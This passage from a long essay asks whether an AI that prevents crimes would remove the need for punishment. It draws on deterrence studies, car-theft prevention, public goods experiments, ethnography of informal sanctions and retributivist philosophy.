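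Studies of very long sentences have had similar results. In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors began taking gun cases to federal courts, which gave felons far longer sentences than the state did, and researchers found no apparent effect on gun homicide. California's "three strikes" law had more effect. It threatened people who had two convictions for serious or violent felonies with 25 years or more in prison for a third. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared these people with others who had been tried for a second such felony but convicted of a lesser offense. Those with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower. The two economists calculated that the imprisonment probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

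The threat of a short jail sentence can be surprisingly effective when the sentence is likely and would come soon. In a randomised trial of ways to get people to pay overdue court fines, the imminent threat of a short time in jail worked very well, a result the researchers called "the miracle of the cells". Nagin takes the name as a reminder that a certain consequence deters people only if it is unpleasant.

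Nagin interprets these studies as showing that extra punishment has diminishing returns, so adding five years to a twenty-year sentence deters hardly anybody. He doesn't try to settle how much crime existing penalties prevent compared with having none. He thinks this is irrelevant to policy on serious crime, because nobody would recommend cutting sentences to zero. But someone who argues that preventive AI removes the need for punishment would recommend that. *Getting Deterrence Right* (2025), a Cambridge University Press post about a book on deterrence, complains that the basic question of whether legal punishments deter at all was being overlooked.

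The larger reviews don't settle the question either. *Is Deterrence Effective?* (Dolling, Entorf and colleagues, 2009) analysed 700 studies and found that their results depended partly on the research methods. *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime* (van Rooij, Kuiper and Piquero, 2025) listed thirteen ways punishment might affect crime, five that would reduce it and eight that would increase it. It found the evidence for many of them mixed and inconclusive.

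The evidence on reoffending is clearer. In *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending* (2021), Petrich, Pratt and colleagues combined 116 studies and found that custody has no effect on reoffending, or slightly increases it, compared with sentences such as probation. The Danish Ministry of Justice's *The effects of punishment in relation to offenders, the population and victims* (2020) likewise reports that studies typically find no effect from longer sentences. Traffic offences are an exception, as harsher punishment does seem to reduce reoffending. But all these studies are of people whom the threat of punishment had already failed to deter, so they don't measure how many others it stopped.

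Malouke Kuiper, one of the criminologists behind the list of thirteen, goes further in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Do harsher punishments make society safer?* Kuiper has found no evidence that harsher punishments reduce crime, and argues that people often think about crime and its consequences less rationally than the classical theory supposes. This is a fair objection to the example of Leo, who calculates before stealing a bicycle. But it is a weaker objection to keeping some penalty, because people who are bad at weighing three years in prison against five can still notice that a police officer is nearby.

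If the certainty of being caught is what deters people, mild punishments ought to work very well alongside a preventive AI, because it would catch nearly everyone and courts wouldn't need to be harsh. The closest real programmes have had mixed results. Project HOPE, which began in Hawaii, gives people on probation a short, prompt stay in jail when they break the rules. *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs* combined 24 evaluations of similar programmes and found an average effect on reoffending of −0.058, which is statistically significant but very small.

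Focused deterrence has done better. In these programmes, police and community groups typically identify the people most likely to commit serious violence, warn them directly about the consequences, and offer them help. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* covers 50 controlled evaluations, nine of them randomised, and estimates that the programmes reduced crime by 23% relative to comparison groups. Because the programmes combined threats with help, it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from deterrence.

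An AI might also weaken deterrence if it stopped people without anyone else finding out. Nagin suggests that the certainty of being caught is a powerful deterrent partly because an arrest has consequences whatever sentence the court passes. Friends and family find out, and the person may lose a job. Leo's mother would hear about the bicycle if the AI locked it to the rack and called the police, but not if a God Machine made him forget about it.

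### What happened when technology blocked crimes

Criminologists have studied partial versions of what a preventive AI would do for about fifty years. They call it situational crime prevention, which means changing the circumstances in which people commit crimes rather than changing the people. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* notes that few of these measures make a crime impossible. Most just make it harder, riskier or less rewarding.

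Ronald Clarke (2012), in *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?*, recalls that many criminologists disliked this approach when he and his colleagues in the British government proposed it in the 1970s. The critics expected displacement. If opportunity only determines where and when a thief steals, a thief who can't steal one car will steal another.

When England began requiring steering locks on new cars in January 1971, thieves seemed to switch to older ones. *Situational measures and mechanisms* gives figures from London, where thieves took 917 cars in 1969 and 918 in 1973. The number of new cars among them fell from 192 to 47, but the number of older cars rose from 725 to 871. Germany required the locks on old cars as well as new ones, and according to Clarke, car theft there fell immediately and stayed down. Evidently many thieves would switch to an easier car but not to another crime.

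The best study of this kind concerns the engine immobiliser, which cuts off a car's electrical circuits when the key is not in the ignition, so that thieves can't start the engine by connecting the wires. The European Union required immobilisers in all new cars from October 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) estimates the effect on theft from Dutch records of 24 car models between 1995 and 2008. Because the requirement depended on when a car was built, and not on how likely thieves were to want it, the paper could compare cars from before and after the change. The comparison allows for the usual theft rate of each model and age, and for changes in theft from year to year.

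An earlier version of *The engine immobiliser* (2016) found that an immobiliser cut a car's risk of theft by 72%. Older cars without the device became about 26% more likely to be stolen, though this estimate is imprecise. Overall, car theft fell by 46%. The published version lowers the overall fall to 40% and calculates that it took 34 immobilisers, at 50 euros each, to prevent one theft. Thieves don't seem to have switched to motorcycles in large numbers, since motorcycle theft was falling over the same period.

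Rich expects impossibility structures to displace little crime from one victim to another, because they cover a whole class of crime at once. Steering locks and immobilisers suggest that this depends on how quickly the protection spreads. van Ours and Vollaard estimate that it takes about 25 years to replace nearly all the cars on the road, and until then thieves can look for an old one. An AI that protected only the people who could afford it might also shift crime onto everybody else.

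Clarke describes a natural experiment in Germany that tested whether people prevented from committing one crime commit another instead. In 1980 Germany began enforcing a helmet law for motorcyclists. Thieves who took a motorcycle on impulse rarely had a helmet with them, so the police could spot them easily. Between 1980 and 1986 motorcycle thefts fell from 153,153 to 54,208. Car thefts rose by about 6,000 and bicycle thefts fell, so most of the drop of about 99,000 in motorcycle thefts was not offset by thefts of other vehicles.

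In the United States, criminals used to copy the identity of someone else's mobile phone and make calls on that person's account. At its peak in 1996, this fraud cost up to $800 million a year. It disappeared after the phone companies changed their systems, and there was no sign that the criminals had turned to the next most common method, opening accounts with false identity papers. Clarke also cites a review of 102 studies of situational measures. It found no displacement in 68 of them, and where displacement occurred, it was never complete. In 39 studies, crime also fell beyond the places or targets the measure was meant to protect.

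This is encouraging for preventive AI, since it suggests that people who are stopped from committing one crime don't necessarily commit another instead. It is much less helpful for deciding whether to abolish punishment. Car theft remained a crime in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008, so a thief who couldn't start an engine still had to consider whether trying again was worth the risk that the police would arrive. The immobiliser study measures what blocking crime adds to the threat of punishment, and nobody has yet tried blocking it without that threat.

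### Cars that will not start

Americans have argued for decades about whether cars should stop their drivers from doing dangerous things. Rich recounts that in the 1970s the government briefly required new cars to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the driver put on a seat belt. The public hated it, and some people complained of "Big Brotherism". Congress then forbade the Department of Transportation to require the devices. Public opposition can end a policy like this even if the technology works.

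Alcohol interlocks have lasted longer, mainly because courts impose them on convicted drunk drivers rather than on everyone. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes them as proven to prevent drunk driving in this group. But sober people with no convictions would probably resent taking a breath test before every trip.

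In 2021 Congress ordered the agency to require something less intrusive in all new passenger cars, namely a system that detects drunk or impaired drivers without their doing anything and then prevents or limits driving. NHTSA was supposed to issue the rule by November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. It told Congress in February 2026 that no production car could yet measure a driver's alcohol level in this way. Drunk drivers were involved in crashes that killed 12,429 people in 2023, so the agency has good reason to want the technology. But it also estimates that a system with 99.9% accuracy could make millions or tens of millions of mistakes a year. (One mistake in every thousand of the country's 227 billion annual car trips would actually be 227 million.)

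Impatient campaigners at Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) insist that the technology already exists. Opponents call it a "kill switch". The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* reports that they tried to remove its funding early in 2026 but lost in the House of Representatives by 268 votes to 164. A separate bill to repeal the requirement was still waiting for a committee vote. By late October, according to Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), the agency had not formally proposed a rule.

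Europe has mostly chosen to warn drivers instead. In July 2024 the EU began requiring all new cars to have a system that warns drivers who exceed the speed limit or eases off the accelerator, but the driver can override it. *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) reports that driver monitoring became mandatory in new cars there on 7 July 2026. Software that predicts crimes is even further from preventing them, because somebody still has to act on the prediction. In February 2025 the EU banned systems that use only a profile of a person to predict whether that person will offend.

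So even for drunk driving, which does enormous harm and which hardly anyone defends, q is close to zero for drivers without a conviction. Deterring them depends mostly on police patrols and the fear of losing a licence.

### Who would be left to deter?

In the model so far, everyone has the same chance of getting past the AI. In practice, some people would be far better at it than others. Suppose an AI blocks 99% of bicycle thefts, but Leo's cousin has built a jammer that always works. For her, q is zero, and she will steal the bicycle unless the penalty is above £2,000, just as she would if there were no AI.

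This is the best reason to accept Rich's view that conduct has to remain criminal even after technology blocks it. The people who get through would mostly be determined and skilled, and the AI by itself would give them nothing to fear. A sensible law might combine a very small penalty for people whom the AI stops, to discourage repeated attempts, with something close to the present penalty for people who, like the cousin, defeat it.

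Rich thinks that with so few offenders left, the police could concentrate on them and catch a larger share for less money. But he also thinks they might decide that bicycle theft was no longer a problem and move to other work, in which case the most dangerous offenders would be the most likely to escape punishment. In the model, this neglect could undo everything the AI had achieved for deterrence. At q = 0.99, a penalty of £20 is enough to deter Leo if the police catch half of all thieves, but the penalty needed goes back up to £2,000 if they catch only one in 200.

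A safeguard can also become less effective over time. For the first few years, thieves could rarely defeat an immobiliser that met the EU's standards. Some stole the keys from changing rooms and restaurants, or took the car away on a lorry. After about ten years, van Ours and Vollaard report, thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics so that they could start it without the original key. Car theft was still a crime in the Netherlands, so thieves who could get past the immobiliser still faced the threat of punishment.

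## Does social order depend on punishment in ways an AI could not replace?

Even if an AI stopped every burglary and stabbing, people would still have to keep agreements, share work and decide which strangers to trust, and they could still come into conflict over these things. Many thinkers have held that people cooperate in these ways only because they punish those who fail to do their part. If they are right, people in a world without punishment might be perfectly safe but unable to sustain even small joint projects, such as a choir.

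### Promises without a sword

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who lived through a civil war, argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no common power over them would be in a war of all against all. Promises alone would not end it, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Suppose Joan agrees to bring in Peter's harvest today if he brings in hers tomorrow. Once his harvest is in, Peter has nothing more to gain by helping her. Joan expects this, so she stays at home and they both lose part of their crops. Hobbes's solution was a sovereign who would punish promise-breakers severely enough that they would lose more than they gained.

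Modern theorists often represent this problem with a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version in Francesco Guala's *Reciprocity*, a 2012 article on punishment and cooperation, Joan and Peter would get 2 each if they both kept the bargain and 1 each if neither did. If only one kept it, that person would get 0 and the other 3. Whatever Joan does, Peter gets 1 more by breaking his word than by keeping it, and the same is true for her. So two selfish people end up with 1 each when they could have had 2 each.

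A sovereign changes these numbers. If everyone who breaks a bargain pays a fine of 2, cheating an honest neighbour brings in 1 rather than 3, which is less than the 2 from honesty. A preventive AI would keep the numbers the same but remove the option of cheating. Joan and Peter would get 2 each without anyone having to threaten them. That looks very much like a sovereign without punishments, and Yudkowsky's "living peace treaty" is more or less the same idea.

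Prevention would work best for promises *not* to do something. Hobbes thought people without a government would often attack each other out of fear, each wanting to strike first. An AI that made attacks impossible would also remove that fear. But Peter promised to *do* something, so the AI would have to prevent him from staying in bed. It could march him to the field, which would be forced labour, or bring in the harvest itself. It could also take a deposit from him and give it to Joan if he didn't turn up, which would be compensation rather than punishment. If it rained all day, somebody would have to decide whether he had broken his promise, but a judge can settle that without making anyone suffer.

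Many bargains don't even need a judge. If Joan and Peter expect to be neighbours for years, she can stop helping him once he has cheated her. Say that after each harvest there is a probability *d* that they will face the same choice again. Honesty brings Peter 2 every year. Cheating brings him 3 this year and 1 in every later year, because Joan no longer cooperates. Over the whole time they can expect to be neighbours, honesty is at least as good for him if

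2/(1 − d) ≥ 3 + d/(1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ ½. So an even chance of meeting again is enough. Guala explains that this kind of cooperation is limited to fairly small groups, whose members care about the future and hear accurately about who cheated. Those conditions often fail in a city full of strangers. An AI could help with the last of them by keeping an honest record of broken promises.

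### Paying to punish free riders

In a larger group, refusing to help hurts the honest members along with the cheat, a drawback Joan didn't face. Economists study this problem with the public goods game. In a common version, four players get 20 tokens each and decide, without consulting one another, how many to put into a joint project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, including any who contributed nothing. A contributed token is therefore worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gives it up.

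| What the players do | A free rider earns | A contributor earns |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute everything | – | 32 |
| Three contribute everything and one contributes nothing | 44 | 24 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | – |

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students in Zurich play this game anonymously for real money. Each student played ten rounds of the ordinary game and ten with punishment, in which players saw what everyone had contributed and could then pay to reduce each other's earnings. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. The first two points cost the punisher one token each, and further points cost more.

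Suppose the three contributors in the middle row of the table each give the free rider two points. His earnings fall by 60%, from 44 tokens to 17.6, so he would have done better to contribute. Each punisher ends up with 22 tokens instead of 24. The four players have 83.6 tokens in total, barely more than the 80 they would have had if nobody had contributed.

The option of punishing raised contributions sharply, though it should have made no difference if all the players were selfish and knew it. A purely selfish player would never pay to punish a stranger he won't meet again. In groups that stayed together, players contributed 7.5 tokens on average without punishment and 17.0 with it. In the last round, 53% of them contributed nothing without punishment, while 82.5% of the same people contributed everything with it. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, punishment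 still raised average contributions from 3.7 tokens to 11.5. Writing about a later experiment by the same two economists, Sigmund (2007) points out that punishers who will never meet a free rider again know that any improvement in his behaviour will benefit only other people.

In the early rounds, punishment left Fehr and Gächter's groups poorer, because the fines and fees cost more than the extra cooperation brought in. By the last round, the stable groups earned about 20% more than they did without punishment, and the reshuffled ones about 10% more. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* describes a 50-round version by Gächter and others in which the gains from teamwork grew while the costs of punishment shrank. According to Guala, earnings rose because the long game made punishment almost unnecessary. The threat of punishment therefore seems to produce most of the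 benefit in these experiments, and players are worse off mainly while they are learning whether others will carry it out.

### Punishing the wrong people

Students in Zurich turn out to be unusually sensible punishers. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and a player could spend one token to take three from somebody else. Here are the average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in five of the cities:

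| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In Muscat and Athens, players spent a lot of money punishing people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Some of this looks like revenge, since players who had just been punished were more likely to punish cooperators in the next round. Across the 16 cities, average contributions were lower where this "antisocial punishment" was more severe (a correlation of −0.90). Antisocial punishment was also more severe in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging.

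Herrmann and colleagues suggest that informal punishment works better alongside good courts. If so, closing the courts and leaving punishment to neighbours could go badly, because people might use it for revenge. But a correlation across 16 groups of students can't show that the courts were responsible. The rule-of-law index also covers the likelihood of crime and violence and how well contracts are enforced, and a preventive AI might improve those without punishing anyone.

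People who punish consistently may still be enforcing a bad rule. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) used a game in which contributing to a project lost money for both the contributor and the group. Players contributed more when they could punish each other, and everyone ended up poorer.

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on when punishment helps. The researchers varied 14 features of the game at once, including the number of players, the number of rounds and whether people could chat. They had 7,100 people play under 360 sets of conditions, arranged in 180 pairs that differed only in whether punishment was allowed. They measured group earnings on a scale where 0 is what a group makes if nobody contributes and 1 is what it makes if everybody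 contributes everything.

Punishment raised average contributions from 73% of players' money to 80%, but average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second round of experiments with new conditions, earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, which could just about be chance. The effect varied widely. In that second round, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 under the most favourable conditions and cut them from 0.72 to 0.40 under the least favourable.

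The best predictor of whether punishment would help was whether the players could talk to each other, which mattered more than three times as much as any other feature. Punishment also did better when players could reward one another. The amount of damage a punisher could do for each coin spent hardly mattered, although Alsobay and colleagues warn that their statistical model may have missed an effect. If suffering held these groups together, one would expect harsher punishment to work better.

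Players in these experiments could always choose to free ride, but a preventive AI would take away that choice. If it moved all 20 tokens from every player's account into the project, each player would receive 32 tokens, and no one would need to be punished. Governments do something similar by making employers deduct income tax from wages before workers see the money. This works well for money, but it would be much harder to get a fair share of effort from someone who sits at the back of a team meeting looking at his phone.

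### What the pygmies did about Cephu

Guala doubts that costly punishment holds real societies together. He accepts experiments on it as a way of measuring how people feel about free riders. But in most of them, players can object only by paying to punish the free rider, who can't retaliate. When experimenters allowed retaliation, players avenged about a quarter of the punishments, and cooperation fell back to roughly its level without punishment. Those groups' earnings were also among the lowest in public goods experiments.

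Guala's best example of how people punish in practice comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who lived with Mbuti pygmies in central Congo. The men hunted by standing in a long arc with nets while the women drove animals towards them. One day a man called Cephu crept forward, put his net in front of everyone else's and caught the first animal. The others noticed, and on the way home they criticised him behind his back and the young men laughed at him. At an emergency meeting Cephu argued that he deserved a better place because he was a chief, and another man quietly replied that anyone so important was welcome to leave. Cephu's group of a few families was too small to hunt on its own. He apologised and offered to hand over the meat. The others searched his camp and took all of it, including what was in his wife's cooking pot. Later somebody brought the family some food.

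The rest of the camp lost almost nothing by this, and they got to eat the meat. Other field evidence is similar. Of 171 episodes of punishment that Polly Wiessner recorded among bushmen in Botswana, only 2% involved a physical confrontation, and nobody was seriously injured. The Hadza of East Africa mostly deal with lazy or stingy people by moving away from them. From about 1200 to 1800, villages in the Italian Alps wrote charters to protect their shared pastures. The guards kept a third of every fine, so they profited from punishing people, but they seldom fined their fellow villagers.

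Defenders of the experiments reply that paying to remove someone's tokens stands in for things people do in ordinary life. Fehr and Gächter cite the 1984 miners' strike in Britain, when mining communities threw strike-breakers out of football teams and choirs and made them sing on their own in chapel. They also argue that even easy punishment puts some burden on the punisher, since the first person to speak up may make an enemy. Guala grants this, but thinks the practical advice is still to keep that burden small. Another reply is that a punishment can be rare because the threat of it works. Guala acknowledges that the Alpine villagers may have paid few fines because they rarely broke the rules.

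What the punisher risks or loses is a side issue for the worry about AI, though. Guala has no doubt that sanctions are crucial to social order, and Cephu was humiliated and went hungry for a while. These cases show that people can keep order in small groups without prisons, using gossip, ridicule, the threat of exclusion and the return of what somebody took. A preventive AI could let all of that continue. These methods work less well in a city, where someone who is ridiculed can move to another neighbourhood.

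### Durkheim and the honest majority

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim thought that punishment mattered most for its effect on law-abiding people. According to *Punishment and Social Solidarity*, he believed that punishment rarely deters or reforms anyone, and that its true function is to reaffirm a community's shared values in a kind of ritual. Durkheim wrote that an act is a crime because people condemn it, rather than the other way round. When a court sentences a thief, honest people see that others share their outrage, which keeps them together. If thieves went unpunished, honest people would gradually stop feeling bound to the rules and to each other.

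If Durkheim was right, an AI that prevented every crime could damage society, because crimes bring honest people together. Researchers could test his theory by telling some people that an offender was punished and others that the same offender got away with it. The people who heard about the punishment should end up more certain that the act was wrong, or more attached to their community.

*Punishment And Solidarity* reports a randomised survey experiment of roughly this kind with 5,042 Americans. It found no support for the theory, though punishment did seem to reduce the anger people felt on learning about the crime. This is one survey, and reading a short description of one crime is very different from a lifetime of seeing trials and headlines. Better evidence would come from following a country for decades after it stopped punishing something that most people there thought was wrong.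 But countries usually stop punishing an act after many people have changed their minds about it, so it would be hard to tell cause from effect. The same problem affects the finding by Herrmann and colleagues that students punish free riders harder in societies with stronger civic norms, since the punishment might strengthen the norms or result from them.

There is very little evidence that punishment has the effect Durkheim described. Even if it does, the ritual seems to depend more on public condemnation than on suffering. Durkheim told trainee teachers that the point of punishing a pupil is to express blame, and that the pain is a side effect. People also affirm their values without punishing anyone, as when they give medals to firefighters or attend funerals. Condemnation alone might seem unconvincing if a thief could keep the television he stole, but the court could make him return it.

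### Punishing to look trustworthy

Someone who confronts a bully on a victim's behalf may also be showing others that he can be trusted. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, argue that this is one reason people punish wrongs that did not affect them. Their theory works only if trustworthy people, on average, risk less or gain more by punishing than cheats do. A trustworthy person may, for example, have more friends to protect her from retaliation and more to gain from the victim's gratitude.

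Suppose Joan is looking for a business partner. A trustworthy one would earn her £100 and a cheat would cost her £200. If half of the 100 candidates are cheats, picking one at random would lose her £50 on average. But suppose she knows that 40% of the trustworthy candidates have punished someone for selfishness, compared with 10% of the cheats. Then 20 of the 25 punishers are trustworthy and 5 are cheats, so picking one of them at random would earn her £40 on average.

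Jordan and colleagues tested the theory with pairs of people online. One person in each pair could first pay to punish a stranger who had refused to share money with someone else. The other then decided how much money to entrust to the first. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the first person chose how much to give back. People entrusted punishers with 16 percentage points more of their money than non-punishers, and they were right to, because punishers returned 8 percentage points more.

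In another version, the first person also had a chance to share money with a stranger. Fewer people then chose to punish (30% instead of 41%), and those who did were no more trustworthy than the rest. Helpers were much more trustworthy than non-helpers, and people trusted them with 37 percentage points more of their money. So kindness seems to win trust better than punishment does, at least when people have a chance to be kind. Under a preventive AI, Joan would not need to know whether her business partner might murder her, but she would still want to know whether he pays his bills. She could learn more about that from how he treats people than from whom he has punished.

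### Near peers

A powerful AI might never need to punish anyone, and people could stop punishing one another for the wrongs it prevents, but they might still need to punish other wrongs. Macias called punishment a crude mechanism for dealing with near peers. No person would be a near peer of the AI, but Joan and Peter would still be roughly as strong and clever as each other. If the AI does nothing about broken promises, Joan is no better able to stop Peter from breaking his than she was before.

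People of nearly equal power are not very good at punishing each other. Guala cites the Yanomamö of the Amazon, whose one-on-one club fights tend to spread until the village splits up, unless the elders can control them. Punishment seems to work better when one side is much stronger, as when Cephu faced the whole camp. A modern state is vastly more powerful than any burglar, but it still punishes burglars because it can't keep a police officer in every home. The ability to prevent wrongs would make punishment unnecessary, but power alone doesn't guarantee that ability. A very powerful AI that was instructed to stay out of people's private lives would be in much the same position as the state.

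A preventive AI might even lead people to punish each other more, because many now hold back for fear of retaliation. Guala describes a study of the Chaldean community in Detroit, whose members will confront a neighbour about recycling but respond to serious misconduct with gossip, which protects them from his anger. If an AI made violent revenge impossible, they could safely confront him in person, and so could anyone else with a grudge. This might mostly hurt free riders in Boston, but in Athens or Muscat, if the students there are representative, it could hurt people who had done their share just as much.

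## Would wrongdoers still deserve punishment?

Deterrence and cooperation are both effects of punishment. Many people think a murderer should go to prison because he deserves it, even if imprisoning him achieves nothing. If they are right, there would still be a reason to punish past crimes even if an AI stopped every future one.

### Kant's island

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014), retributivists think it is good in itself when a legitimate authority gives wrongdoers the punishment they deserve, and wrong to punish them more than they deserve. Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher who has defended this view, holds that punishment is justified because offenders deserve it.

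The encyclopedia illustrates the view with an example very close to the case of a preventive AI. A judge has to sentence a rapist. Since the crime, an illness has left him physically unable to rape again, and he has enough money that he will never need to steal. The judge could send him to a tropical island he has always wanted to visit, provided that he regularly reports to a prison to be filmed in uniform. The state would post the videos online and the secret would never come out, so everyone else would think he was serving hard time, and the fake sentence would deter them as well as a real one. Real punishment is therefore not needed to protect people from him or to deter others, but many people still feel there is some reason to treat him more harshly.

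In 1797, Immanuel Kant imagined an island whose people decide to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. Before they leave, he wrote, "the last murderer remaining in prison would first have to be executed". Otherwise, Kant thought, the whole people would share the murderer's guilt, because they had failed to insist on justice. In Kant's version, the islanders might also execute the murderer to stop him from killing again elsewhere. A preventive AI would remove that reason, leaving only the question of whether he deserves to be punished.

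This passage has given Kant a reputation for bloodlust. Duindam, in *How can punishment be justified?*, defends him by pointing out that Kant forbade anyone to punish out of hatred and thought people had a duty to forgive. On Duindam's reading, the island example is about equality. People who have done equally serious wrongs should get the same punishment, even if one of them was still waiting for his when the society broke up.

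Suppose two men rob a jeweller together. The police catch one at once, and he serves his full five-year sentence. They catch the other four years later, and he gets the same sentence but has served only one year when the AI starts preventing harm. If the government releases him then, the first man can fairly complain that he served four more years for the same robbery. But keeping his partner in prison for another four years wouldn't give him back any of his own, so it isn't obvious that his complaint is a reason to keep anyone locked up.

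Kant was less consistent about punishment than his reputation suggests. Vilhauer's *Kant's Mature Theory of Punishment, and a First Critique Ideal Abolitionist Alternative* collects remarks from across his career that are hard to reconcile. In his lectures, Kant said that governments punish to prevent crimes, not because someone has committed one. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he agreed with Plato that perfect institutions would not need punishment. Vilhauer thinks this last remark, at least, is compatible with Kant's island example, because people can hold any theory of punishment and still think it would be good to have no crimes to punish.

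Vilhauer imagines a preventive AI in the form of "ticklebots" that make would-be criminals collapse in giggles before they can finish their crimes. Kant thought the state could rightfully use some force to stop people from interfering with each other's freedom, and tickling seems a mild way to do it. But the ticklebots would make no difference to the last murderer, because he has already killed someone and, on Kant's mature view, must still die for it.

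### The prisoners on Monday morning

The hardest case is that of people already in prison when the AI starts work. Suppose Frank is then four years into a twenty-year sentence for murder. If the point of punishment is to prevent wrongs, as Bentham and Hart thought, his remaining sixteen years no longer have a point. A retributivist will say that Frank deserves them just as much as he did before the AI started work.

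Even someone who cares only about prevention has a reason not to promise Frank's release in advance. Suppose the government announces in June that the AI will start on 1 January and that all prisoners will be released the same day. Anyone who commits a murder on 20 December will then spend less than two weeks in prison. To keep deterring people until the end of the year, the government has to say that murderers will serve their full sentences. But once the AI starts, the threat will no longer be needed, and carrying it out will only make people suffer.

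According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren Quinn argued that if it is rational to threaten people with punishment, it is also rational to punish those who commit the crime anyway. This argument might let the government keep its word without claiming that anyone deserves to suffer. It would not necessarily keep Frank in prison, because the government could limit its promise of full sentences to murders committed after the announcement, and Frank committed his four years before it.

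Retributivists have a different problem, which is justifying the expense and harm of punishment. American states spent over $51 billion on prisons and related services in 2015. Courts also convict some innocent people, officials sometimes abuse their power, and prisoners' families suffer though they have done nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that giving wrongdoers what they deserve could not plausibly justify all this by itself, and that only a large reduction in crime could. If so, a preventive AI would take away the benefit that justifies prisons, and a retributivist might have to agree to close them while still believing that Frank deserves to be in one.

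Punishing one more person is easier to justify when the system already exists, as it does for Frank on Monday morning. The prison already has walls and guards, so keeping him there for another year costs relatively little. But the cost per prisoner will rise because no new murderers will arrive. Suppose the prison holds 500 people and costs £25 million a year, or £50,000 each. If only ten are left after fifteen years, and the running costs have fallen to £5 million, each of them costs £500,000 a year. The retributivist could reply that the AI might confine Frank to his house for almost nothing. The AI would also convict fewer innocent people in future because it would see who did what, but it wasn't there to see whether Frank was guilty.

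Some retributivists would say that releasing Frank is unjust whatever it saves. Rosebury argues in *The Intrinsic Good of Justice* that people agree on only a small part of what "justice" means. Retributivists can define the word to include punishing wrongdoers as they deserve, but then they should admit that a just punishment may be morally wrong. So calling Frank's release unjust would not settle whether to release him.

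This kind of desert also needs a defense. Hart found it a mysterious piece of alchemy that turns two evils, wickedness and suffering, into something good. Moore answers by imagining that he has committed a terrible crime. He hopes that he would feel "guilty unto death" and welcome his punishment, and he thinks it would be condescending to hold other people to a lower standard. But a person can have good reason to feel guilty without giving others a reason to hurt him, and if he feels as guilty as Moore hopes, his guilt may be punishment enough. Jeffrie Murphy, who once argued for retributivism, later suspected that a kinder and less angry person would have found it less appealing.

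Feelings about desert are hard to test in ordinary cases, because the people who seem to deserve prison are often also the people everyone would like to keep away from. Even with the rapist on his tropical island, a reader may be quietly wondering whether he will recover. A preventive AI would make such worries groundless. Anyone who still wanted Frank in prison after living safely beside released murderers for ten years would have better evidence that desert was what they cared about. (Habit could be another explanation.)

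### Would a retributivist miss crime?

Retributivists think punishment is good in itself, but only for people who deserve it because they have done wrong. They may therefore have less reason to worry about AI than it first seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on their view, it would be better if nobody ever did wrong, but once somebody has, punishing the wrong is better than leaving it unpunished. The entry compares this to grief, which is fitting when someone you love has died, although nobody would arrange a death to create more grief.

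The philosopher Victor Tadros has found an awkward consequence of some versions of retributivism. If it is good for wrongdoers to suffer, then a woman already in great pain from an illness would improve her situation in one respect by committing a crime, because she would then deserve the pain. Retributivists can reply that the crime's harm far outweighs this supposed improvement. A better answer, which the encyclopedia recommends, is that suffering has value only when somebody imposes it as punishment for a particular wrong. Under either answer, retributivists have no reason to want more crimes.

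A retributivist can welcome an AI like the God Machine, which stops people from deciding to do wrong. But if the AI steps in only after the decision, like the drone that catches Colin's wrist, the retributivist would think many people still deserved punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that attempted murder deserves punishment almost as clearly as murder does, so if every attempt failed, nearly as many people might deserve prison as do now.

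### Does blame have to hurt?

Someone could think Colin's attempt calls for a response without thinking he ought to suffer. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished the condemnation a punishment expresses from the burden it imposes, such as a fine or imprisonment, which he called "hard treatment". Communicative theorists find it much easier to explain why a wrongdoer deserves condemnation than why he deserves hard treatment.

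But then a guilty verdict might be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a country could have criminal law without punishment. Its courts would call people to answer for serious wrongs, publicly condemn the guilty, and then release them. If a preventive AI were operating, Colin could leave court without putting Ruth in danger.

The British philosopher R. A. Duff thinks a verdict alone would not be enough. He sees punishment as a kind of secular penance. A burden such as unpaid community work keeps the offender's attention on what he did, when he would probably rather think about something else. It is supposed to help him repent and reform, and to let him apologise in a way that takes effort. If Colin spent only two minutes apologising to Ruth, she might not believe he was sorry.

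This view faces serious objections. An apology forced by a court isn't worth much, and a liberal state arguably shouldn't try to improve its citizens' characters. Colin should also be free to listen to the court and remain unpersuaded. Still, Duff's theory gives a reason for imposing a burden even when nobody is in danger. But it fits community service much better than sixteen more years in a cell, so it offers little support for keeping Frank in prison.

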